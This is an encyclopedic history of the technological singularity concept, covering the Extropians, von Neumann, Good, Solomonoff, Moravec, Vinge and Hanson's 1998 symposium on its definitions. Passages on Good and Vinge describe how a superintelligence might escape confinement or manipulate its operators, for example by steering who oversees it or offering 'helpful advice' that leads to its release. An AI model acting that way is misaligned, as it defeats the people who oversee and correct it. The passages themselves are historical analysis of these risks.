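# The technological singularity: origins of the idea and the transhumanist disputes over its timing

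## Who the Extropians were and what they expected

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history when people create an intelligence greater than their own, and that intelligence, rather than humanity, begins to drive events. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the term in the 1980s and early 1990s. Much of the early argument about it took place among transhumanists, especially on the email list of the Extropians, a small group in California. They took the idea seriously but disagreed about almost every part of it.

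Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, including ageing, death and limits on memory, intelligence and mood. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took part in the list's discussions in the 1990s. His history of the movement, *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), traces its roots to the Enlightenment's confidence in reason and science. He thinks the biologist Julian Huxley was probably the first to use the word, in 1957, as a name for the belief that humanity as a whole could transcend itself. The modern sense comes from Max More, the Extropians' co-founder. More (1998) wrote in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* that transhumanists share the humanist's attachment to reason, progress and human well-being. They are also willing to redesign the human being to the point where the result, which they call a "posthuman", might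 no longer count as human.

California suited the Extropians. The historian McCray (2012), in *California Dreamin’*, describes the 1970s as a decade preoccupied with limits. The Club of Rome published its *Limits to Growth* report in 1972, and in 1976 Governor Jerry Brown told the state assembly that an "era of limits" was beginning. A few engineers and enthusiasts on the West Coast rejected this outlook. They wanted space colonies, atom-by-atom manufacturing and an end to involuntary death, and the computer industry received them warmly. Many of them kept to separate clubs for interests such as space or freezing the dead, and Bostrom credits the Extropians with getting these clubs to talk to one another.

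### A magazine, an institute and a list

More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and read philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s. While there, he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American company that freezes the dead, according to *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story in the British newspaper the *Observer*. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and met Tom Bell, a fellow graduate student and later a law professor, who signed his Extropian writing "T. O. Morrow".

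Bell coined the word "extropy". Writing as Morrow (1996), in *Original inspiration for 'extropy'?*, he recalled playing with the standard equations of physics in his journal on the evening of 10 January 1988, replacing grams with bits. Density, in grams per cubic metre, became resolution, in bits per cubic metre. By the next day he had worked his way to entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, and he wanted a name for movement in the opposite direction, towards greater information. He explained in a 1997 message to the list that "negentropy" already existed but had a narrow technical definition. Extropy never acquired a definition of that kind. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined it as a measure of intelligence, energy, vitality, opportunity and several other good things, but gave no unit or procedure for measuring them.

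In *The Extropian Creed* (2000), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes that the first issue of *Extropy* appeared in August or September 1988 in an edition of fifty copies. He remembers a mixture of life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and futurist philosophy. More and Bell then founded a nonprofit, the Extropy Institute. Bostrom dates its founding to 1992, while the Munk Debates biography *Max More* gives 1990. In a 2023 comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More recalled that two graduate students with no money had started it.

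The email list dates from 1991. Perry Metzger, a subscriber, set it up, as More confirmed in 2001, and soon handed it over. The institute held its first conference in 1994. Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of artificial intelligence research, gave the keynote at the second, in Santa Monica in 1995. By March 1997 the magazine was moving to the web, and More (1997) described the list in *Extropy Institute information* as the institute's most popular service. McClellan had already called it the group's real meeting place, where the most committed members posted enormous essays every night.

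For its first five years the list was private. More explained in August 1996 that this was partly to let people speak freely without their words reaching an employer. That summer the list moved to a new server with a public archive. A subscriber complained that anything of value on the old list was "essentially lost", and More could only suggest that people repost their best messages. Historians of the singularity debate therefore have a fairly full public record from July 1996 but a much thinner one for earlier years.

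New subscribers received a set of rules, which the list's manager, David McFadzean, reposted in October 1996. He asked them not to debate the basics, and warned that arguments for socialised medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, were "likely to be refuted, and finally ignored". The list also had a private legal code for quarrels, with a judge and an appeals adjudicator. The ban on debating basics probably shaped what members did argue about, since they could still disagree about when and how technology would defeat death, but not about whether it could or whether death was bad.

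### The members

The group was tiny. In 1995, McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people reading the list. McClellan found the institute "just scraping by" in an upstairs office at More's apartment in Marina del Rey. Goertzel gives the magazine several thousand subscribers before it went online, which is hard to reconcile with those figures unless most subscribers neither became members nor read the list.

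The Extropians McClellan describes were computer programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians. Romana Machado fixed bugs in Apple's Newton handheld computer, modelled lingerie on the side, and shared a house with two other Extropians to raise one another's productivity. Regina Pancake built props for science fiction films and came to the group through cryonics, which had attracted her after a car crash. McClellan was writing a colour piece for a Sunday paper and clearly enjoyed the handshakes and invented names, so he may well have picked the members who would most entertain readers. But he ended by admitting that he had heard scientists in respectable American laboratories discussing the same ideas.

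Most accounts agree that the Extropians' politics leaned libertarian. More told McClellan that private owners would take better care of the oceans and the air. Goertzel thought the vast majority of Extropians wanted to abolish all or nearly all government, while McFadzean wrote in a welcome message only that many subscribers called themselves libertarians. When Bostrom described something like anarcho-capitalism as part of the doctrine in 1997, More objected that the movement's official principles had never included it, and Bostrom apologised on the list. More had a case on the wording, but one of the principles at the time was "spontaneous order". In his later history, Bostrom still described the original creed as having a clear libertarian flavour.

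A few of the regulars come up repeatedly in the disputes over the singularity. McClellan considered Robin Hanson, later a well-known economist, the group's chief thinker. Hanson proposed betting markets on scientific questions and worked out what an economy of copied minds would look like. Hal Finney wrote the description of Extropianism that every new subscriber received. He later became a pioneer of Bitcoin, and Alcor froze him in August 2014, as Prisco reports in *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*. Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden. Bostrom, also a Swede, was a young philosopher who would help found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Damien Broderick was an Australian science fiction writer and critic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the youngest of them, was still a teenager when he joined, and Goertzel noticed that he cared more about the singularity than about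 any of the movement's other projects.

Goertzel gives the harshest account of the Extropians. He thought Extropianism gave its followers simple certainties as a relief from the mess of human life. But he conceded that he had known only one Extropian well, the programmer Sasha Chislenko, who had killed himself a few months earlier. His friendship with one member is weak evidence about the psychology of the whole movement.

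### Four technologies

Four technologies carried most of the group's hopes, and of these only the freezing half of cryonics existed.

Superintelligence means a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Its main appeal was that it could do research. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky saw little point in working separately on life extension, robotics and genetic engineering when one could build a computer smarter than its makers and have it solve the remaining problems.

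In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described nanotechnology as manufacturing by machines that place individual atoms and can copy themselves. Copying would make it cheap, since a desktop factory that could build another within hours would soon cost next to nothing. David Krieger, one of Machado's housemates, set out the case in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues. He pointed out that living cells already run on molecular machinery and that some bacteria reproduce in fifteen minutes. This shows that such machinery can evolve, but not that engineers can build Drexler's programmable version, and the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley later maintained that non-biological assemblers were impossible. Krieger thought the technology might arrive in as little as ten years, though his own guess was twenty or twenty-five. The main obstacle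 he mentioned was commercial, because each intermediate stage had to earn enough to pay for the next.

Uploading means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. In Bostrom's outline, technicians first scan a brain in enough detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and photographing the slices. They then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan, combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer. Krieger preferred a gradual version in which tiny computers replace the neurons one at a time, so that no duplicate exists and consciousness continues without interruption. Both versions rest on the assumption that a mind consists only of what its neurons do. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the original person would survive the transfer. Krieger expected an uploaded mind to think hundreds or thousands of times faster than a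 brain.

Cryonics is the preservation of the dead at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. Robert Ettinger launched the idea with a book in 1962, and in January 1967 a Californian group froze its first patient, a retired psychology professor named James Bedford. Two early organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw. Krieger argued that freezing mostly leaves large cracks whose edges still fit together, so a precise enough technology might one day mend them. He also repeated a table that Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, had made popular. In it, people who sign up live if cryonics works and are dead if it doesn't, while people who don't sign up are dead either way, so signing up never gives a worse result. But the table leaves out the price and the probability of success, which Krieger himself called small. Whether signing up is worthwhile depends on how small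 that probability is and what else the money could do.

The four plans depended on one another. Cryonicists had long been vague about how revival would work, and McCray shows how quickly they adopted Drexler's machines as the answer; Alcor's newsletter was already covering molecular engineering two years before *Engines of Creation* came out. Krieger's version of uploading required the same machines, both to examine the living brain and to build a computer able to run it. An uploaded scientist who thought a thousand times faster than a colleague would do a thousand years of work in one, and might use that time to design a superintelligence, which could in turn work out nanotechnology. Anyone who expected one of these advances sooner therefore had a reason to expect the others sooner too. But the four forecasts were never independent evidence, because a mistake about one could spread to all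 of them.

Extropians also had a personal stake in the dates. More told McClellan that they worried about the environment for an unusual reason: "It's not our children and grandchildren we're worried about. It's ourselves." A member who expected cell repair within twenty years might hope to live to see the posthuman future. If the forecast was eighty years, the same member needed a cryonics contract and could stay frozen for a long time if the organisation remained solvent.

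### Four questions

Belief in the singularity involves at least four opinions, though people can easily mistake it for a single opinion that some hold more strongly than others.

The word "singularity" might refer to a point beyond which nobody can foresee events, a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines, or the period when technology advances fastest. Forecasters call a person's estimate of when it will come a timeline. How fast it unfolds is a separate question, because the passage from human-level intelligence to something far beyond it might take an afternoon or half a century, whatever year it starts. A forecast can help people decide whether to hurry the singularity, but the decision also requires a judgement about risks and values.

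Two hypothetical subscribers in 1996, Ruth and Daniel, both give 2030 as the date of the singularity. A poll of dates would record them as agreeing, but Ruth means the year when forecasting stops being worth the trouble, while Daniel means the year when a machine first designs a better machine without help. Ruth expects the change to take several decades to work its way through factories and hospitals. She wants to hurry it because her mother is seventy and may not live to benefit. Daniel expects everything to happen in a week, which would leave nobody time to correct a mistake. He would gladly wait another thirty years, and he has already paid Alcor for cryonic preservation in case he dies first.

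## Where the idea came from: von Neumann, Good and Vinge

Ruth and Daniel can mean such different things by "singularity" because three older ideas share the name: accelerating change; the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design better machines; and the prediction horizon, beyond which useful foresight is impossible. Different writers developed these ideas from the 1940s onwards, mostly without using the word "singularity", and Vinge included all three in a 1993 paper.

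### Accelerating change

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to invent game theory and the modern computer. After von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long tribute, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), in which he recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

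Von Neumann's reputation as the founder of the idea rests on that one sentence. Ulam gave no date for the conversation. He quoted von Neumann directly just before that sentence but not in it, so the phrase may be Ulam's own. Neither man is on record as connecting it with thinking machines. In the same paragraph, von Neumann worries that people might one day lose interest in abstract science and turn to entirely different things.

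"Essential singularity" is a technical term that both Ulam and von Neumann understood. At some singularities a function grows steadily towards infinity. Near an essential singularity it comes as close as you like to every possible value, however small the neighbourhood. Taken strictly, the phrase suggests a future in which almost anything could happen rather than one in which something becomes infinite. It may only have been a figure of speech between mathematicians. But Ulam also wrote that von Neumann used his knowledge of history to forecast events by "a sort of analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where it is known, which breaks down at singularities. Ulam thought most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were amazingly good, but von Neumann also expected another calamity almost immediately afterwards, which never came.

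### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well-behaved, often because it grows without limit. The function 1/x has one at zero. Whether a growing quantity ever reaches a singularity depends on how it grows, and exponential growth, the most familiar kind of rapid growth, never reaches one.

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage. If N is the quantity and a is its growth rate, then

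$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN, \qquad N(t) = N_0 e^{at}.$$

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, about 35 years at 2 per cent a year. After ten doublings it is 1,024 times as large, and after a hundred it is vastly larger, but it is finite on every date. The curve also has no special moment, because from any point on it past growth looks slow and future growth looks fast.

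Hyperbolic growth is different because the growth rate itself rises as the quantity gets bigger. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to N, which gives

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = cN^2, \qquad N(t) = \frac{1}{c\,(t_0 - t)}.$$

Here each doubling takes half the time that remains before the date t₀. With eighty years to go, the quantity doubles in forty years, then in twenty, then ten, then five. Infinitely many doublings fit into the eighty years, so the formula gives infinity at t₀.

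The best-known example appeared in the journal *Science* two years after Ulam's tribute. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, and they wanted a general formula for human population. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles well enough. The three engineers thought people were different because they can communicate. A large population can cooperate so closely that it plays against nature like a single player, and each additional person then makes everyone a little safer and more productive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, as a₀N^(1/k), and solved the resulting equation. Fitting the solution to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, they obtained

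$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{\tau^{0.99}},$$

where τ is the number of years left until the date 2026.87. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola above.

At the start of 1960, τ was 66.87. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives about 64, and dividing 179 billion by 64 gives a population of 2.8 billion, a little below the real figure of about 3 billion. The formula gives 6.9 billion for the start of 2000, almost 27 billion for 2020, about 205 billion for the start of 2026, and infinity late in 2026.

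The fit had an error of five and a half years either way, so naming a day was a joke. The decimal in 2026.87 falls in mid-November. The 13th was von Foerster's birthday, as the University of Illinois Alumni Association notes in *Ingenious* (2020), and in 2026 it would be a Friday. The paper also jokes that Charlemagne, given the formula and the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and that our descendants will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". Its serious purpose was to argue for holding families to just over two children. Science News (1960) ran the story under the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026*.

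In 1994, halfway to the date, the mathematician Brad Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula. But the growth rate, which the formula said should rise from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 3 per cent in 1994, had peaked at around 2 per cent in the late 1960s and fallen back to about 1.5 per cent. The total therefore still seemed to support the theory a quarter of a century after growth had stopped following it. When 13 November 2026 arrived, about 8.3 billion people were alive. Even with doomsday pushed back by the full five and a half years, the formula would still require 33 billion on that date.

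No population can be infinite, so the singularity in the formula meant only that the formula had to fail by that date. It failed because people had fewer children. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, explains the failure as the breaking of a feedback loop. More people had meant more inventions, which had supported more people, until population growth slowed. He speculates that artificial intelligence could restore the loop, since money could then buy researchers directly.

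### The intelligence explosion

Machines that design machines would close that loop without people in it. Von Neumann came near this idea in a 1949 lecture on automata (machines that follow rules), which Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject. Von Neumann argued that below a certain level of complexity an automaton can build only things simpler than itself. Above that level the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and capable than itself. In 1951 Alan Turing expected that machines, once they had started to think, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control.

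Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, turned this into an argument. He described an intelligence explosion in 1959, but the version usually quoted is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

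The opening steps follow from the definition. If people have built the best machine they can, and that machine is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their best work, which is itself. But the improvements could shrink with each generation. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100, the next adds 50, the one after that adds 25, and the gains keep halving. Each machine is better than the last, but none reaches 200. An explosion requires gains that stay steady or grow as the machines improve, and Good gave no reason to think they would.

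Good's definition also compares the machine with any one man, however clever, but no one man designs a large computer. A machine could outperform the best engineer and still design computers more slowly than the industry that built it.

Good knew that someone would first have to build an ultraintelligent machine. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since "it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but answered that for twice the money it could probably be made ultraintelligent. Much of his case depends on this claim, which he called only "fairly probable". He also answered an objection from science fiction, in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He thought such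 a machine could keep improving itself instead.

Good ends the monograph by estimating that it is "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He did not calculate this, and he introduced his conclusions as mainly his own opinions. He was wrong about the date but much more accurate about the design. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn through reward and punishment, somewhat as a child does, and handle ordinary language with ease. He also thought its artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters.

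People who quote the argument usually leave out how important Good thought the machine was. He began by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. Another author had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times that, or one "megakeynes". But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine could turn out to be good or bad for the world, because the human race might become redundant.

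The docility condition bothered Good for years. In 1959 he wrote that the outcome could be anything from utopia to extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one of these "oracles", under United Nations control, since several might come into conflict. By 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he had concluded that being ready to cut off the power would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He wanted people to watch the machine's motives, as they should with politicians, and hoped they would discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

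### Solomonoff and Moravec

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning theory, added a timetable to Good's explosion in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). He imagined a community of artificial researchers, as able as human ones, working to build faster computers. If they take four years to double their own speed, the same amount of work will take them two years the next time, then one year, then six months. The intervals add up to eight years, at the end of which speed is infinite. Solomonoff called this the "infinity point". Computing speed in his model follows the same hyperbola as population in von Foerster's.

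Solomonoff's machines get faster but not necessarily cleverer, whereas Good's get cleverer. Either version can fail without the other, because chips may reach a physical limit on their speed, and a fast mind may run out of ways to improve itself. Neither argument needs a prediction horizon. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* that many later writers use "singularity" for the explosion alone.

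Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, brought the subject to a wider audience with *Mind Children* in 1988. He extrapolated the growth of computer power to estimate when hardware would match the brain. He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, but admitted that they would threaten human existence. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, he argued for going ahead anyway, because a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would sooner or later destroy a culture that stood still, and a larger and more capable culture would have a better chance of coping. Good had also offered survival as a reason for haste, but Moravec spelled out the dangers. Of these, only the virus gives much reason to build the machines in this century rather than the next, because the others are so unlikely to happen that soon.

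### The prediction horizon

The idea that superintelligence would make the future unpredictable also has more than one source. Good had written that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz discussed Good's machine in an article called *The Ignorance Explosion*, and thought it unlikely that "a merely intelligent man" could predict its effects. Vinge reached the same idea through a practical problem in his second job, writing stories set in the future.

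Vinge named the idea in January 1983, in a one-page opinion column in the magazine *Omni*. Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* reproduces the page. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own work, Vinge calls the column "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". He compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the centre of a black hole, where the known equations of physics stop giving sensible answers. The singularity in von Foerster's formula is an infinity, but Vinge used the word for a failure of understanding, which can happen without anything becoming infinite.

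Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* is built around this gap in knowledge. Its characters have sealed themselves in fields that stop time, and they come out to find that the rest of humanity disappeared in the twenty-third century. Nobody knows why, though some suspect an attack and others think the human race turned into something they can't recognise. Those who sealed themselves in shortly before the disappearance own far better equipment than those who left only a few years earlier, which shows acceleration through the people who lived during it. Vinge never explains the disappearance. To do so, he would probably have had to describe what he thought no one could describe. In an afterword, he said that he did not really expect the human race to vanish so cleanly.

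### Vinge's paper for NASA

Vinge presented the full argument to a NASA symposium in Ohio in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, began by announcing that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He gave four ways it could happen:

- Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than a person.
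- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman mind.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge thought that having several routes made the event more likely. But he said that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and he added in a later reprint that the fourth does too, indirectly. The routes are therefore not fully independent, and all four would be held back if hardware stopped improving.

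Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that the change would be fast. Animals adapt by natural selection, which tests each change in the real world over generations. People can simulate the results of an action in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations faster still would surpass people by as much as people surpass other animals. It could also create an even more intelligent successor in less time. Vinge thought that developments people had expected in a million years might come within a century, and that the change itself could take a month or two, or a day or two.

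Vinge called this an "exponential runaway", which is wrong if he meant it mathematically, because exponential growth never reaches infinity at a particular date. A more serious problem is that his analogy with evolution leaves out experiments, which thinking cannot replace. A mind that can imagine a million new drugs in an afternoon still has to test them to find out which ones work. People do solve problems faster than evolution, but much of their knowledge came from experiments, which can go only as fast as the thing being tested.

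Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind that is only fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind that is better in kind. He suggested that running a dog's mind at enormous speed might produce a thousand years of a dog's life but no human insight. This is why his singularity is more than Solomonoff's infinity point, and why he believed strong superhumanity was the kind to think about, although it is also the kind people can say least about.

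Vinge based his claim about the limits of prediction on the experience of his fellow writers. Those who tried to write carefully about future technology "felt an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their best extrapolations led to something unknowable, and soon. He called the singularity a point where people must discard their old models. By 1995, he was saying in a *Wired* interview kept in Elon University's archive of predictions that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". He was less strict in his own paper, where he forecast that superhuman minds would exchange thoughts at rates far beyond speech and would copy and merge pieces of themselves. His account therefore seems to allow some knowledge of what lies beyond the singularity, much as a chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win without being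 able to predict the moves.

### Could anyone avoid it or guide it?

Vinge considered that the singularity might never happen. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had both argued against machine minds. Hardware could also fall short. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed. If they were right, the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. Computer performance would then level off early in the new century, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Vinge thought such a world would look like a golden age, but that progress would end there.

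Vinge thought that if the singularity is possible, nobody could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that banned the research would only ensure that somebody else got there first. This argument is weaker where competitors can trust or watch one another, but Vinge treated competition as fixed and did not discuss treaties or inspection.

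Vinge was equally doubtful that a superintelligence could be confined. Drexler had proposed keeping such machines behind physical barriers or rules so that people could examine their results and use those results safely. Vinge compared the machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time. Over some years of thought, he argued, the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" for the masters that also led to escape. He thought that rules built into the machine's mind would make it less capable if they were strict enough to be safe, and that competition would favour machines without them.

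Vinge thought people could still guide the singularity through small choices about its starting conditions, though he admitted that they might not know which choices were right. He mainly suggested paying more attention to what he called intelligence amplification, or better partnerships between people and computers. He proposed letting mixed teams enter chess tournaments, building computer tools for artists, and treating the internet as a combined human and machine mind. He thought this route would be easier than creating artificial intelligence, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human being.

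Vinge had also hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer, but by the end of the paper he could not say that it was. One of his readers had warned him that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, and Vinge conceded that a mind built from nothing might turn out kinder than one built on a human mind. He was left preferring to keep more options open. He believed in an early singularity but was plainly uneasy about it, and wrote that he would be more comfortable viewing it from a thousand years away than from twenty.

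### How the ideas reached the Extropians

Vinge quoted both Ulam's sentence and Good's argument, and disagreed with part of each. He thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argued, people would merely have more technical riches than they could absorb. He credited Good with the idea of a runaway but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. This is a little unfair to Good, who had discussed both human redundancy and human extermination. But Vinge combined largely unrelated texts into one account, with accelerating change as the background, the intelligence explosion as the cause and the prediction horizon as the result.

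Vinge allowed anyone to copy and distribute the paper, and NASA kept it on a public server. The *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly different version that winter, when the Extropians' list was two years old.

They already had most of the other ideas. In *What is the Singularity?*, Smart (2001), a futurist who promoted the idea, traces its history from the books of FM-2030, born F. M. Esfandiary, whose optimistic manifestos of the 1970s helped prepare the way for transhumanism. Minsky's *Society of Mind*, Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and Moravec's *Mind Children* followed between 1985 and 1988, just as More and Bell were starting their magazine. In the 1990s More, Hanson, Bostrom, Moravec and above all Vinge took the discussion online. Smart warned that the start of his history was "not entirely accurate". So little of the list survives from before July 1996 that it is hard to say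 who first brought Vinge's paper there or how members received it.

Smart's article hints at how much the movement owed to that paper. He cited Vinge when suggesting that von Neumann may have been the first to speak of a singularity, and he directed readers to the Extropy Institute's website for Hanson's critical discussion of Vinge's concept. Smart estimated that only a few tens of thousands of people had come across the idea of the singularity by 2001, mostly through the web. He accepted the acceleration but rejected the claim that the future beyond it must be incomprehensible.

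## What the word meant to those who used it

By late 1996 the Extropians were using the word in several ways. That November Yudkowsky proposed a form letter to introduce newcomers to the singularity, which would include a definition. Finney pointed out that some members took the word to mean a literally infinite rate of progress, while others meant a point in history after which life would be too different for people from before it to comprehend. He thought people of the 1990s were already in the middle of a singularity in the second sense, since someone from a few thousand years ago would find most of what they did incomprehensible. Sandberg wrote on his transhumanist website that there was "no clear definition".

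### Hanson's symposium

In 1998 Hanson tried to define the word more precisely. He explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version in particular. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and anyone could join a debate on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September.

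Good, Moravec, Minsky, Drexler and the physicist Freeman Dyson were all on the invitation list, but none contributed a comment. The thirteen who did included three science fiction writers (Broderick, Gregory Benford and David Brin) and a large group of transhumanists, among them Bostrom, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself. The symposium is therefore good evidence of what transhumanists meant by the word, but it provides little evidence of what scientists in general thought of the idea.

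Hanson told Yudkowsky during the debate that he had picked one man's concept, Vinge's, "exactly to avoid this elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky answered that the singularity was a real event that happens to a civilisation, and that Vinge had noticed it rather than invented it. On this view, people can talk about the singularity before they can define it, just as they talked about gold before they knew any chemistry. But nobody could point to a singularity, as they could to a lump of gold, to check that they all meant the same thing.

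Hanson wanted a precise claim, but Vinge reduced his idea to two points: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of another few years of technical progress, and that it would bring "forms of progress that are qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, Vinge (1998) repeated both points and added that they placed no restriction on what the post-human world would be like. Hanson gave up the same day. He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to keep a debate focused, and now concluded that Vinge just meant big changes would come when superhumans did.

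Two days later Yudkowsky posted a mock-biblical but fairly accurate account of the debate, in which each man sees the singularity according to his profession. Vinge, the mathematician, sees models breaking down. Hanson, the economist, sees another revolution proceeding at a knowable pace. Yudkowsky, who loves intelligence, exalts it above everything else.

### The competing definitions

Bostrom's comment gave the clearest analysis. He thought the word could refer to at least three separate things:

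- **Verticality:** technology starts to develop extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** people create machines more intelligent than themselves.
- **Unpredictability:** beyond some point the future is not just unknown, but impossible to know about in advance.

Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which belonged to the definition. If technology raced ahead and superintelligence arrived, but people predicted the results quite well, then either there had been no singularity, or there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past one another. Vinge settled part of it by calling verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence.

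Sandberg had divided the subject differently, in a scheme that Broderick passed on to the symposium. In a *transcension*, people turn themselves into something completely different and unknowable, through uploading or other changes to their minds and bodies. The *inflexion point* is where accelerating progress begins to slow. The *prediction horizon* is the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what is happening.

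The Extropians' official definition of the singularity, or the nearest thing they had to one, was the inflexion point in technological progress. In the FAQ by Hibbert and colleagues, Dani Eder and Peter McCluskey reasoned that technology speeds up its own growth, but that this growth must eventually slow as technology approaches physical limits such as the speed of light. Progress is fastest at some time in between, and they called this moment singular only because it happens once in human history.

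Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives the standard equation for growth of this kind. If X is what people know, K is everything there is to know, and r sets the pace, then

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = r\,(K - X)\,X.$$

Growth is almost exponential while X is small, and fastest when X is half of K. If K is 100, the product (K − X)X is 900 when X is 10, 2,500 when X is 50, and 900 again when X is 90. This singularity does not require superhuman minds. People living through it would have trouble recognising it, because they would need to know how much remained to be discovered.

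Alexander Chislenko, a programmer Goertzel had known, no longer expected a single event. He preferred the term "concept horizon", meaning the limit of what a particular observer can follow. Different people reach it at different times, and he thought most people had already passed theirs. He was also suspicious of growth curves, and remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be the size of a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Forecasters had plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, then computing power, and he thought they always chose whatever was about to peak.

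Broderick called the event "the Spike", after the shape of technology's curve on a graph, and gave his 1997 book that title. But he explained it as a barrier to confident anticipation, which is a different idea, because a very steep curve can still be easy to forecast. Yudkowsky's comment defined the singularity as runaway positive feedback, which was the definition closest to Good's. The feedback could be slow, with technology improving minds that then improve technology, or fast, with a program rewriting itself.

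McCluskey wanted to drop the word, because its mathematical meaning encouraged people to expect everything to change at once. He suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Vinge agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness. He liked "the transcendence", though he worried that it sounded religious.

### A superintelligence in a slow world

Imagine that researchers build a superintelligence in 2040. It produces mathematics that nobody can follow and designs better machines than any engineer can. But mines, factories and drug trials take as long as they always did, nobody has altered their own brain, and an ordinary street in 2060 looks much as it did in 2040.

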